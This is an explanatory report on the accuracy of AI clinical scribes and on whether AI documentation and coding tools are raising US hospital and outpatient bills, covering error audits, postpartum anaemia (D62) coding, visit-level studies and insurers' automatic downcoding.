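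None of these figures is the true rate, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an error. If a note leaves out a vitamin supplement that the patient mentioned, a strict reviewer may call that sensible editing and a lenient one may call it an omission. The strict reviewers confirmed a larger share of the alleged errors that they could settle by looking at the text. They confirmed 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses and values, but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions and 4.5% of the alleged cases in which a note recorded a plan as done or a possibility as definite.

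This helps explain why earlier audits seem to contradict one another. According to Fox and colleagues, a 2025 audit by Biro and colleagues found that omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of another's. In two other studies, the share was 76% and 86%. In the new audit it was only 23%, behind wrong details at 33% and additions at 29%. The scribes in the new audit did not necessarily omit less, because omissions would have been the largest group if the models had verified alleged omissions as readily as alleged inventions. Scribes do differ, though, since the same reviewers judged both of Biro's products and still found a gap between them.

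Studies also differ in whether they report omissions as a share of all errors or the share of notes that contain one. If a note has one omission and nine invented details, omissions make up only a tenth of its errors, but it still counts as a note with an omission. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues found one in 18% in the pilot at the University of California, Davis. These rates are much closer than the shares of errors suggest, though the two teams used very different methods, so the agreement may be partly luck.

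Ontario's auditor general found that AI scribes recommended by the province regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The finding came from tests with two simulated conversations, which are enough to show that approved products make such errors but far too few to give an error rate that can be compared with the other audits.

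The strict count can miss errors that matter for automated decisions. The models treated a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note. In another check of 40 omissions they had rejected, 10 had been rejected because of this rule. A coding tool that uses only the diagnosis section will miss a fact recorded elsewhere, though a doctor who reads the whole note will find it. The lenient count, by contrast, includes awkward wording and other faults that would never change a code. The rate of decision errors could be well below both figures or, for a system that depends on one badly filled field, above the strict one.

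### What sign-off catches

Fox and colleagues counted errors in drafts that no clinician had yet signed. They did not measure how well clinicians check drafts, so we don't know how many of these errors would have reached the record. The outside clinician spent a median of two minutes checking each alleged error, even though it was already marked. One missing diagnosis took almost 14 minutes to confirm because the clinician had to go through the whole transcript. A GP who signs a note remembers the consultation, but has to find the errors without any marks. Software can only partly replace this checking, since automated judges often miss omissions too.

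In the summer of 2024, physicians in the Davis pilot rated 356 draft notes from their own visits. Besides the omissions, they reported hallucinations, or details the model had made up, in 11.5% of drafts. In another 9.3%, the scribe had recorded something from the conversation incorrectly, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. Most errors seemed mild, and 68% of the drafts raised no concern at all. But 19 drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

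These physicians had volunteered for the pilot and were filling in a survey that asked about each type of error, which ordinary sign-off does not do. Nobody knows how many of the 143 notes (14.9%) that physicians left unedited had errors, because the editing data came from a different set of notes. If the unedited notes had errors as often as the rated drafts, about 46 of them would have entered the record with a mistake. The real number is probably lower, because physicians have more reason to leave a good draft alone.

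GPs report a similar mixture. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 32% of the scribe users said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. They reported that errors were most common when several people were in the room, which fits the Davis draft that attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. The survey could only capture errors that the GPs noticed.

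Researchers have to know where the errors are to measure how many doctors miss. A different study by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient may do better, but a reply is usually shorter than a clinical note and should be easier to check.

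In a 2026 study that Fox and colleagues cite, staff at a scribe company found a comparable gap in clinical notes. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged possible errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software was too quick to flag them. Given the experiment with the two instructions, it would be unwise to assume that missed errors explain the whole gap.

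### Whether clinicians make the drafts less certain

Restoring a word such as "possible" to an AI scribe's draft matters especially for coding, because American outpatient claims exclude diagnoses described as uncertain. If the draft omits the word and the clinician doesn't put it back, the claim can change.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied how clinicians at University of California Health edited hedges, terms such as "may" and "likely" that express uncertainty. They compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted outpatient notes from two scribe products with the final notes. For each sentence a clinician had reworded, software compared the old and new words and counted the hedges.

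In 4,803 sections, clinicians added a hedge to reworded text that had none, and in 3,135 they removed every hedge from the text they reworded. When the team scored the edits by whether each hedge leaned towards certainty or doubt, 3,440 sections had become less certain and 2,516 more certain. The tendency was the same for both products, so the drafts seem to have sounded somewhat more certain than the clinicians wanted.

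But the effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Clinicians also made the text longer, and longer text has more room for hedges. In the sections with at least one hedge, the reworded text grew from an average of 12.75 words to 19.8. The number of hedges rose from 6,990 to 10,381, but their rate fell slightly, from about 5.5 per 100 words to 5.3. The list of hedges also included "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with a diagnosis.

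The method could also understate the change. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times. It added doubt, but the score didn't register it because both words counted equally as uncertain. The swap probably wouldn't affect an outpatient claim either, since either word should keep the diagnosis off it. For these claims, the edit that matters is adding a hedge where there was none. The main comparison also left out sentences that clinicians deleted or wrote from scratch, which far outnumbered the reworded ones.

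Zhou and colleagues measured what clinicians changed but did not assess whether the changes were right. Some clinicians may have restored a doubt they had expressed during the visit. Others may have added one for legal protection, which clinicians in earlier interviews gave as a reason for hedging. Those who removed "possible" may have done so because a test result had since arrived. Someone would have to compare the edits with the recordings to tell these cases apart.

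### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April and on 44 stories from people who answered a separate survey. Several of the stories described errors in AI summaries that a professional had not noticed. One patient found a wrong diagnosis and got it corrected, but was upset that staff called it a typo.

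Stanciuc describes more of the cases Healthwatch collected. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", so the patient's summary described a condition associated with multiple sclerosis. Another summary recorded an instruction to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. Stanciuc writes that nobody in these cases was misled by a hallucinated fact, but the Prozac instruction looks hallucinated.

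Forty-four stories from volunteers can't provide an error rate, and people with a complaint are more likely to volunteer. One volunteer said a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch concludes that it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do.

The poll is better evidence of how far patients can be relied on to catch errors. Of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of anyone using a scribe. Many of their clinicians probably weren't using one, but some patients learned only afterwards that a scribe had been used. Of all those polled, 69% would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician committed to checking the text. The patient who found the wrong diagnosis was a healthcare professional with the training to recognize the error.

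## Postpartum anaemia codes and hospital payment in the United States

Few patients would notice an extra diagnosis code, such as D62, on a hospital bill that their insurer pays. D62 is the ICD-10 code for acute anaemia after blood loss. Anaemia is a shortage of healthy red blood cells, and heavy bleeding during childbirth can cause it. Between 2022 and 2025, some American hospitals began to record D62 for far more new mothers, and a federation of insurers suspects that AI is part of the reason.

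### How one code changes the price

American insurers mostly pay hospitals a set price for each type of inpatient stay, rather than a separate fee for each item or service. Each type is called a diagnosis-related group, or DRG. Medicare's list has had 768 groups since October 2026, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*.

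Software called a grouper assigns each admission to a group. *ERRATA*, a notice from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists the grouper's inputs as the diagnosis and procedure codes and the patient's age, sex and discharge status. The list does not include the clinical note. Each group has a weight reflecting how much such a stay typically costs compared with others. The hospital's payment is roughly its base rate multiplied by the weight.

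Many groups come in two or three versions, and the patient's secondary diagnoses determine which one applies. A secondary diagnosis is any condition other than the main reason for the stay. Some, including the one coded D62, count as a complication or comorbidity (CC), and the most serious count as a major one (MCC). Cheryl Ericson, a specialist in clinical documentation, explains in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that about a quarter of diagnosis codes are CCs or MCCs. To qualify as a CC, a condition should lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients.

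CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.1 Definitions Manual* assigns a caesarean in which the mother is not sterilised to group 786 if the claim has an MCC, 787 if it has only a CC and 788 if it has neither. The weights below come from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital*, which reprints Medicare's final table for the 2026 fiscal year. CMS replaced them on October 1, 2026. The $10,000 base rate is invented to simplify the arithmetic.

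| Delivery without sterilisation | Group | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean, no CC or MCC | 788 | 0.9588 | $9,588 |
| Caesarean, with a CC such as D62 | 787 | 1.1168 | $11,168 |
| Caesarean, with an MCC | 786 | 1.6495 | $16,495 |
| Vaginal, no CC or MCC | 807 | 0.6742 | $6,742 |
| Vaginal, with a CC such as D62 | 806 | 0.7540 | $7,540 |

Adding D62 to an otherwise uncomplicated caesarean raises the payment by $1,580, or about 16%. For a vaginal birth, the increase is $798, or about 12%. If the mother already has another CC, D62 doesn't increase the payment, because one CC is enough for the grouper to assign the higher-paying group.

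The higher price is reasonable on average, because patients in group 787 stay a mean of 4.2 days, against 3.2 days in group 788. But the grouper doesn't check whether an individual mother stayed longer or needed more care, so a hospital that sends her home on the usual day gets the same $11,168.

### The rise in D62

In March 2026, Blue Health Intelligence, a company that analyses claims for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, published a study of this kind of coding, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). The study used claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 under private insurance plans with about 62 million members.

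The team first looked at all admissions whose group depends on a CC or MCC. The share with one rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the biggest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other 90%. Maternity stood out, particularly the code D62, so the team compared hospitals where the D62 rate had grown by more than 30% with the rest.

| Share of maternity admissions | D62, spring 2022 | D62, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
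|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with fast growth in D62 | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Doctors often treat severe anaemia after childbirth with a blood transfusion, which also appears on the claim. In the fast-growing hospitals, use of the anaemia code D62 tripled, while transfusions rose by half from a low starting point. That is 83 more anaemia codes and four more transfusions per 1,000 mothers. Wennberg and colleagues call this "discordant care", meaning that patients look sicker on the claim but do not receive the expected treatment.

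One Blue Cross plan then audited maternity cases at a hospital system with some of the country's fastest growth in D62 coding, from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The plan and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5% of the system's new mothers had the condition in 2024.

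This audit is the best evidence that some of the codes were wrong, because it checked them against the patients' charts, but it covers only a single extreme case. The study doesn't report the number of charts reviewed or the criteria used, and an insurer's doctor may judge a borderline case more strictly than the doctor who treated the patient. The study also doesn't report whether the hospital system used AI.

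### Anaemia without a transfusion

For the other hospitals, the argument depends on transfusions, and hospital groups criticised this part first. Shawn Stack of HFMA, quoted in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), said that doctors treat many cases of postpartum anaemia with iron, medication or observation, so "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis."

Ericson makes the same argument from the coding rules. A hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if it led to clinical evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay or extra nursing. It can therefore report anaemia for a mother whose nurses monitored her more closely because of her blood loss, even if she received no blood.

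The study's figures support them. In early 2025, hospitals where use of D62 hardly grew gave about 13 transfusions for every 100 D62 codes. Even if every transfusion went to a woman with the code, most women with the code had none. The lack of a transfusion therefore can't show that a particular code is false.

At the fast-growing hospitals, transfusions fell from 20 per 100 D62 codes in 2022 to about 10 in 2025, going from above the rate at the other hospitals to slightly below it. The fast-growing hospitals had apparently started to code milder cases. Some of these women may have had real anaemia that the hospital used to leave off the claim, and others may have had only the normal drop in blood count after a birth. Haemoglobin results, iron prescriptions and lengths of stay would help to separate the two groups, but the study reports none of them.

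Ericson accepts that some hospitals over-report the condition and that some consulting companies have "pushed the boundaries" of what qualifies. She would not ask a surgeon to consider the diagnosis just because a patient had routine daily blood counts. By her standard, much of the growth could be improper, even though the insurers' transfusion test is poor.

### From $22 million to $2.3 billion

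Wennberg and colleagues estimated the cost of coding in general by comparing what the plans paid in 2024–2025 with what they would have paid if the mix of complex and simple admissions had stayed as it was in 2022–2023. For example, if a hospital has 1,000 admissions, a complex one costs $5,000 more than a simple one, and the complex share rises from 47% to 60%, the method attributes 130 × $5,000, or $650,000, to coding.

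This removes the effect of rising prices but not the effect of sicker patients. If all 130 extra patients really had complications, the method would give the same $650,000. The study needs separate evidence that the patients were no sicker, and its only such evidence is about anaemia in new mothers.

The study estimates a total of $22 million for D62 in maternity care over its whole period, but in *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' federation, attributes that amount to a single year. The study also estimates that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that coding accounted for about a fifth of the rise, or just under two percentage points.

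The figures that made the news are much larger. The federation's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, gives national figures of $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, about $2.3 billion in total. These sums "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI. Neither figure appears in the study, and the federation has outlined only part of its method. The $22 million has the most detailed evidence behind it, but equals less than 1% of the total.

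The federation says it reviewed hospitals that had publicly disclosed their use of AI, or whose vendors had disclosed it, and then found other hospitals across the country with "the same patterns". If the $663 million includes those other hospitals, the reasoning is partly circular, because a rise in a hospital's coding would be used both to identify it as a likely AI user and as evidence of AI's effect.

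A follow-up in September 2026 put the added cost to Blue Cross plans at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of it came from secondary diagnoses that moved a claim into a higher-paying category, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The new example was anaemia after major bowel surgery. The federation said such diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for AI to find. This total and the earlier one cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added.

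### Did AI cause the rise?

The March study sorted hospitals by how fast their coding grew and did not measure which ones used AI. It noted that AI tools were spreading during the same years, but its evidence on adoption consists of surveys and two lists of press releases, which it does not match to the hospitals in the data.

Sorting hospitals by growth in their D62 rate guarantees a contrast, because in any large set some hospitals' rates will rise faster than others. Some of the fastest will also have started unusually low by chance. The fast-growing hospitals did start low, at 4.0% compared with 7.9% at the other hospitals, so almost half of their increase only brought them up to the others' starting rate. They may have been missing real cases before they caught up, but that doesn't easily explain why their rate went on to reach 12.3%.

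The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline before hospitals adopted much AI. In the 10% of hospitals with the biggest increase in complex admissions, the share had already reached 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023. If the baseline covers both calendar years, more than half of the 13-point increase happened before it ended.

Those hospitals may account for less than half of the increase, although Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* reported that they drove most of it. If they handled 10% of admissions, their 13-point rise would account for about a quarter of the total increase, and the 4.2-point rise at all the other hospitals would account for the rest. They would need to handle nearly a quarter of admissions to account for half. A slower rise across nearly all hospitals could have many causes, and hospitals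 were coding more severe illness long before language models could write notes. Wennberg and colleagues cite research that found payments rising with coded severity between 2012 and 2016, without a matching rise in illness.

Still, there is some direct evidence that AI tools raise bills, much of it from the companies that sell them. The study lists a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health, a Californian hospital group that uses an AI scribe, and a 5.1% increase in revenue at Mercyhealth, which uses automatic coding. Another vendor advertises $11.3 million a year in new revenue for McLaren Health Care. Vendors have as much reason to exaggerate these gains as insurers have to exaggerate the costs, and a gain may come from correct codes that staff used to miss. But it would be odd for hospitals to buy these products if they had no effect on payment.

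The federation gives one comparison between a hospital that switched to AI and others in the same state. The hospital's complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced the switch, compared with 0.9% for the others. One hospital is too few, particularly when readers don't know how the federation chose it. A convincing study would track many hospitals before and after known installation dates, and compare each with similar hospitals that had not yet installed anything. It would also separate scribes from coding tools. A scribe might write "acute blood loss anaemia" into a note, while a coding tool might find it in a note that a doctor typed, and only the first could be an error in an AI-generated record.

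Staff at the insurers, which save money if hospitals code less, differ in how firmly they blame AI. Bot Mutiny reports that Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the federation, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role". In Muoio (2026), *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, his colleague Razia Hashmi allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought that upcoding with the help of technology was more likely. Upcoding means billing for a more serious condition or service than the patient's case supports.

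### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), it attributes the rise in coding to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals. When simpler cases are treated elsewhere, the remaining hospital patients are sicker on average, even if nobody's health has changed. The association also points out that clinicians and hospitals are legally responsible for accurate codes, and accuses insurers of cutting payments automatically without reading the records.

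The shift of simpler care to outpatient clinics is a weak explanation for the rise in D62 among new mothers, although it is plausible for hospital admissions in general. American births haven't moved to outpatient clinics the way many operations have. An ageing population doesn't explain much of the rise either. Neither trend would be likely to raise the D62 rate from 2.9% to 23.5% at one hospital system in two years.

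The association cites a 5% rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. This index is an average of the DRG weights. CMS calculates its version from the groups billed on claims, according to its *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026). More D62 codes would therefore raise the index even if patients' health had not changed. Because the index depends on the coding that is in dispute, it is no better as evidence than the coding patterns insurers use to identify AI.

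Ericson offers an explanation that fits maternity care better. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, set safety measures for haemorrhage because of concern about deaths from it. Staff who look more carefully for heavy bleeding will find more of it, and may then record more anaemia. If hospitals improved at different times, their recorded anaemia would jump at different times. This could explain part of the increase, but not why most of the audited cases failed to meet the criteria.

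Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had not captured before, while others "clinically just don't really matter" but still raise the payment. Mild anaemia after childbirth could easily be both legitimate and clinically unimportant. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the makers of billing tools blame the payment system rather than AI. They describe the incentive fairly, but a tool that finds every payable code makes it stronger.

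### How a guess in a note becomes D62

Under the CDC's coding guidelines, a diagnosis code depends on the clinician's statement that the patient has the condition, not on the clinical criteria behind the statement. A coder can't add D62 because of a low haemoglobin result alone, but usually can if a signed sentence diagnoses acute blood loss anaemia and the condition affected the patient's care. An auditor may therefore reject a code later even though the coder followed the rules and nobody cheated. If a language model wrote the sentence and a tired doctor signed it, the coder will treat it as the doctor's own diagnosis.

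Coders treat an uncertain diagnosis as established for an inpatient, but not for an outpatient. The inpatient rule applies to diagnoses described with phrases such as "probable", "suspected", "likely", "questionable", "consistent with" and "still to be ruled out". It exists because hospitals investigate and begin to treat a suspected illness in much the same way as a confirmed one, so the costs are similar. The rule covers secondary diagnoses as well as the main one, with exceptions such as HIV and Covid, which coders may report only when confirmed.

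Elena, an invented patient, has a caesarean and looks pale the next morning. Her doctor says she might be anaemic from the blood loss and orders another blood count. The table shows how different wordings would affect the code in a hospital and in a clinic, assuming the condition otherwise meets the reporting rules.

| Final wording in the signed record | Hospital stay | Clinic visit |
|---|---|---|
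| "Acute blood loss anaemia" | D62 | D62 |
| "Possible acute blood loss anaemia" | D62 | Symptom or test result |
| "Pale, blood count repeated" | No D62 | Symptom or test result |
| "Acute blood loss anaemia ruled out" | No D62 | No D62 |

In the hospital, the first two rows give the same code and the same payment. A scribe that turns "possible anaemia" into "anaemia" has misrepresented what the doctor said, but the grouper receives the same code either way. Turning the third row into the second is the costly mistake. A model given "pale, blood count repeated" might add "possible anaemia" as an explanation, and a doctor might let it stand because it is only a possibility. On an otherwise uncomplicated caesarean, that phrase adds $1,580 to the payment at the invented base rate.

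Summaries of a whole stay create another risk, because the inpatient rule depends on what the doctor still suspects at discharge. Suppose Elena's doctor suspects anaemia on Tuesday but no longer does on Wednesday, after her second blood count comes back normal. A model that condenses three days of notes into a discharge summary could keep Tuesday's "possible anaemia" and omit Wednesday's result. The code would then be wrong, even though every word in the summary came from the chart.

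In a clinic, the risk is instead in the first two rows, where removing a hedge changes the code. Clinicians who restored hedges to the outpatient drafts that Zhou and colleagues studied may therefore have changed some claims. The same edits to a discharge summary would have made it more accurate without changing the payment. To keep D62 off Elena's hospital bill, her doctor would have to delete the diagnosis or write that the second test had ruled it out.

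## Outpatient visit codes and insurers' automatic reductions

American clinics bill most appointments with a visit code, which reflects how much work the doctor did. The claim also lists diagnoses, but the price depends mainly on the visit code. An AI scribe can therefore raise a bill without adding a diagnosis, and several insurers now use software to reduce such bills.

### How a visit gets its level

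The codes run from 99211 to 99215 for patients a practice already knows, and from 99202 to 99205 for new patients. The last digit is the level. Since 2021, doctors have chosen the level by either the total time they spend on the patient that day or the complexity of their medical decisions, as the American Medical Association (2025) explained in a letter to the insurer Cigna. By time, 99213 requires at least 20 minutes and 99214 at least 30. ASP RCM Solutions, a billing company, lists three elements of complexity: the number and complexity of the problems addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk of complications. A visit qualifies for a level if it reaches that level on two of the three.

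Frank, a hypothetical patient, sees a doctor about a sore throat. The doctor also finds that his blood pressure is still too high and raises the dose of his medication. If the doctor types only "sore throat, viral, rest and fluids", the note supports visit code 99213 at most. If an AI scribe also records the uncontrolled blood pressure and the new dose, the note supports 99214, because an uncontrolled chronic illness and a prescription decision both count as moderately complex. Frank's care is the same either way, but the longer note and higher bill are correct.

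A false note can have the same effect. If the doctor only said that they should check the blood pressure next time, but the draft recorded "uncontrolled hypertension, dose increased", the note would support billing a simpler visit at level 4. Fox and colleagues found invented physical examinations in some notes, but these matter less for the price because the examination no longer determines the level.

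Bobby DuPre, a rheumatologist and executive at FMOL Health in Louisiana, thinks the first kind of case is common. He told Trang (2026), in *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs*, that burnt-out doctors often document only enough for a level 3 bill, and that the scribe shows they were doing level 4 or 5 work. The software may also prompt the doctor to consider adding a diagnosis mentioned in conversation. Scribes can occasionally lower the level by reducing the time spent writing the note, which counts towards the day's total.

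### High-level codes at six health systems

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* used insurance claims to follow six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. The table shows the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5.

| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
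|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

Trilliant summarises the increases as 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 for new ones. Its analysis had no comparison group, but its earlier research provides a rough substitute. Across American physician offices, the share of visits coded 99214 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That rise of 6.5 points for one code in five years is not far below the rise for two codes in six years at systems A, C and E, so much of the increase might have happened without scribes.

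The timing also makes it hard to attribute the increase to AI scribes. Trilliant writes that adoption of scribes accelerated in the two years before its March 2026 study, so most of the period it measured came before that acceleration. The 2021 rule change also fell in the middle of the period. High-level coding of established patients kept rising between 2021 and 2024 in every group of diagnoses, but practices may have taken years to adapt to the new rules, so this rise doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of scribes.

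Trilliant thinks better documentation is the more likely cause, but accepts that the causes "are not clearly understood". It argues that fraud would require a conspiracy among software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This is a reasonable argument against fraud, but it doesn't rule out a popular AI scribe making the same error wherever it is used.

Still, the notes had plenty of room to improve. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. Claims data can't show how much of the rise came from filling these gaps, because they include neither the notes nor the conversations.

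### Studies with a comparison group

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), between January 2023 and April 2025. It compared the change in billing among the 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with the change among the rest over the same weeks. This removes the effect of any trend that applied equally to both groups.

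Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week and saw 0.80 more patients. An RVU is the unit Medicare uses to price a doctor's services. At 2025 Medicare rates, the extra RVUs were worth $3,044 a year per physician. According to UCSF, RVUs rose 5.8% and visits rose 2.8%, so about half the RVU gain came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per visit.

The gain per visit was only 0.04 RVUs, or about $1.29. Trilliant uses $10 to $40 as an example of what moving up a level adds. At $10, about one visit in 8 would have to move up a level to produce this gain, and at $40, about one in 31. Adopters chose when to use the scribe, so the effect on the visits it recorded could be larger than the average.

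The comparison accounted for visit length and how ill patients had been, so longer visits or sicker patients are less likely to explain the extra RVUs. But the physicians had volunteered, and the team did not check notes against visits. Holmgren and colleagues therefore leave open whether the increase came from more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

Another controlled study, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, found $167 a month in extra revenue per clinician, associated with seeing more patients. UCSF's figure works out to $254 a month. FMOL attributes $862 a month to extra level 4 visits, and its scribe supplier, Suki, advertises $1,688 in total. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, which may partly explain why these last two figures are higher, but Trang's article mentions no comparison group for either.

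A newer study, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), found a much larger effect. It followed 1,868 physicians in a hospital network that gave them access to the scribe Abridge at different times. Physicians with access had five or six more appointments a month and billed about three more visits at level 4 or 5. The paper reports that work RVUs, the part of the price that reflects the doctor's effort, rose about 20%.

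These figures don't fit together well. The paper gives the gain as about 35 work RVUs a month, or 21% of an average of 226.8, but 35 is only 15% of 226.8. The extra visits can't easily account for the 35 either. The paper values a level 5 visit by an established patient at 2.80 work RVUs, so six more would add about 17. Raising three other visits from level 3 to level 5 would add another 4.5. The remaining 14 or so would have to come from something else, such as procedures or new-patient visits, which carry higher values.

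Aslim and colleagues conclude that the shift to higher levels reflects care that doctors delivered, because scribes document visits more completely. That may be true, but they don't report checking the notes against recordings. Under their explanation, doctors may also have undercoded some visits before and now bill them at the proper level. Coding intensity would still have risen, even if every code is correct.

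McDill (2026) describes a study of Medicare claims across the United States that is due to finish in December 2026. The study will try to separate the effect of seeing more patients from the effect of coding each visit at a higher level.

### What unchanged denials can show

In the UCSF study, insurers denied about the same share of claims from adopters as from other physicians. The denial rate mostly reflects whether claims are complete, covered and consistent, because an insurer normally receives a claim without the note. If a scribe invents an increase in Frank's dose, the clinic sends 99214 with a code for high blood pressure, just as it would for a real increase, and the insurer would probably pay either way. The similar denial rates are therefore weak evidence for the suggestion in UCSF's statement "that AI-generated documentation met payer standards".

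It can also miss disagreements about the visit level, because an insurer that pays a 99214 claim as 99213 has reduced the claim without denying it. Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, warns that some insurers list these cuts as contractual adjustments, the usual label for the difference between a clinic's list price and the price it has agreed with the insurer. A clinic that looks only for denials will not find these cuts. The UCSF data also end six months before Cigna introduced the best-known automatic reduction policy.

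### How insurers lower the level

Downcoding means paying a claim at a lower level than the clinic billed. Cigna's policy, R49, took effect on October 1, 2025, and lowers level 4 and 5 claims by one level. It applies to physicians who, in Cigna's view, consistently bill these levels when the main diagnosis and other details on the claim do not indicate them (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna gave "earache" and "sore throat" as examples of such diagnoses. If Frank's clinic listed his sore throat first, Cigna could downcode the claim even though the doctor also treated his blood pressure.

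Cigna expected the policy to affect fewer than 3% of the clinicians who bill levels 4 and 5. A spokesperson told Trang that the average cut is $50 a visit.

Cigna told Becker's, in *What's new with Cigna?*, that it would review claims "individually" for coding accuracy. The American Medical Association objected that the policy provided no way to review the necessary evidence in advance. Both statements can be true, because software can review claims one at a time without opening any clinical notes. Cigna pays the reduced amount, and the provider can then send clinical documentation and ask for reconsideration, according to ACR's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*.

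Several other insurers have announced similar programmes, as Becker's reported in *The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements* and Dai and colleagues describe.

| Insurer | Claims affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | High-level visits with diagnoses that look too simple | From October 2025, with a pause in California |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts | High-level visits billed by doctors who stand out from their peers | From November 2025 |
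| Anthem Blue Cross of California | Visits selected for review before payment | Delayed to June 2026 pending state review |
| Aetna Better Health | High-level visits | In use by December 2025 |

Many reductions to outpatient visit codes are automatic, though programmes differ and a review before payment may include a person. JUCM's *Insurers Automatically Reduce Pay For Some E/M Codes* reports that insurers use algorithms and claims data to lower the codes, often through outside companies.

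Insurers were downgrading visit codes before AI scribes became common. Solis's *Major insurer reviewing, downgrading some E/M codes for outlier physicians* (2021) described an Anthem programme that selected doctors who billed higher levels than peers with similar patients. Scribes have given insurers another reason to expand such programmes. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts told Trang that its cost per visit had risen by 30% since 2021, probably because of AI, though Trang notes that AI's share of the increase is unclear. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that in a PwC survey of actuaries at 27 health plans, nearly 70% ranked AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers.

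Providers may privately agree that scribes increase coding intensity. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told Trang that insurers, investors and providers all accepted this at a meeting in January 2026. But Pearson also said there was not yet good data for 2025, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

### Objections and appeals

The American Medical Association's main objection is that a diagnosis code can't show how complex a visit was. Under its coding rules, the final diagnosis "does not, in and of itself, determine the complexity or risk". If a doctor spends a visit ruling out a heart problem in a patient with chest pain and concludes that it is heartburn, the claim will list heartburn. If the doctor is still unsure, the outpatient rules allow only the chest pain on the claim. Either way, the claim omits the serious possibility that made the visit complex, and software that relies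 on the diagnosis may undervalue the work.

In such a case, the automatic decision can be wrong even when the doctor's note is accurate, because the software never receives the note. A better scribe would help only if it also changed what went on the claim.

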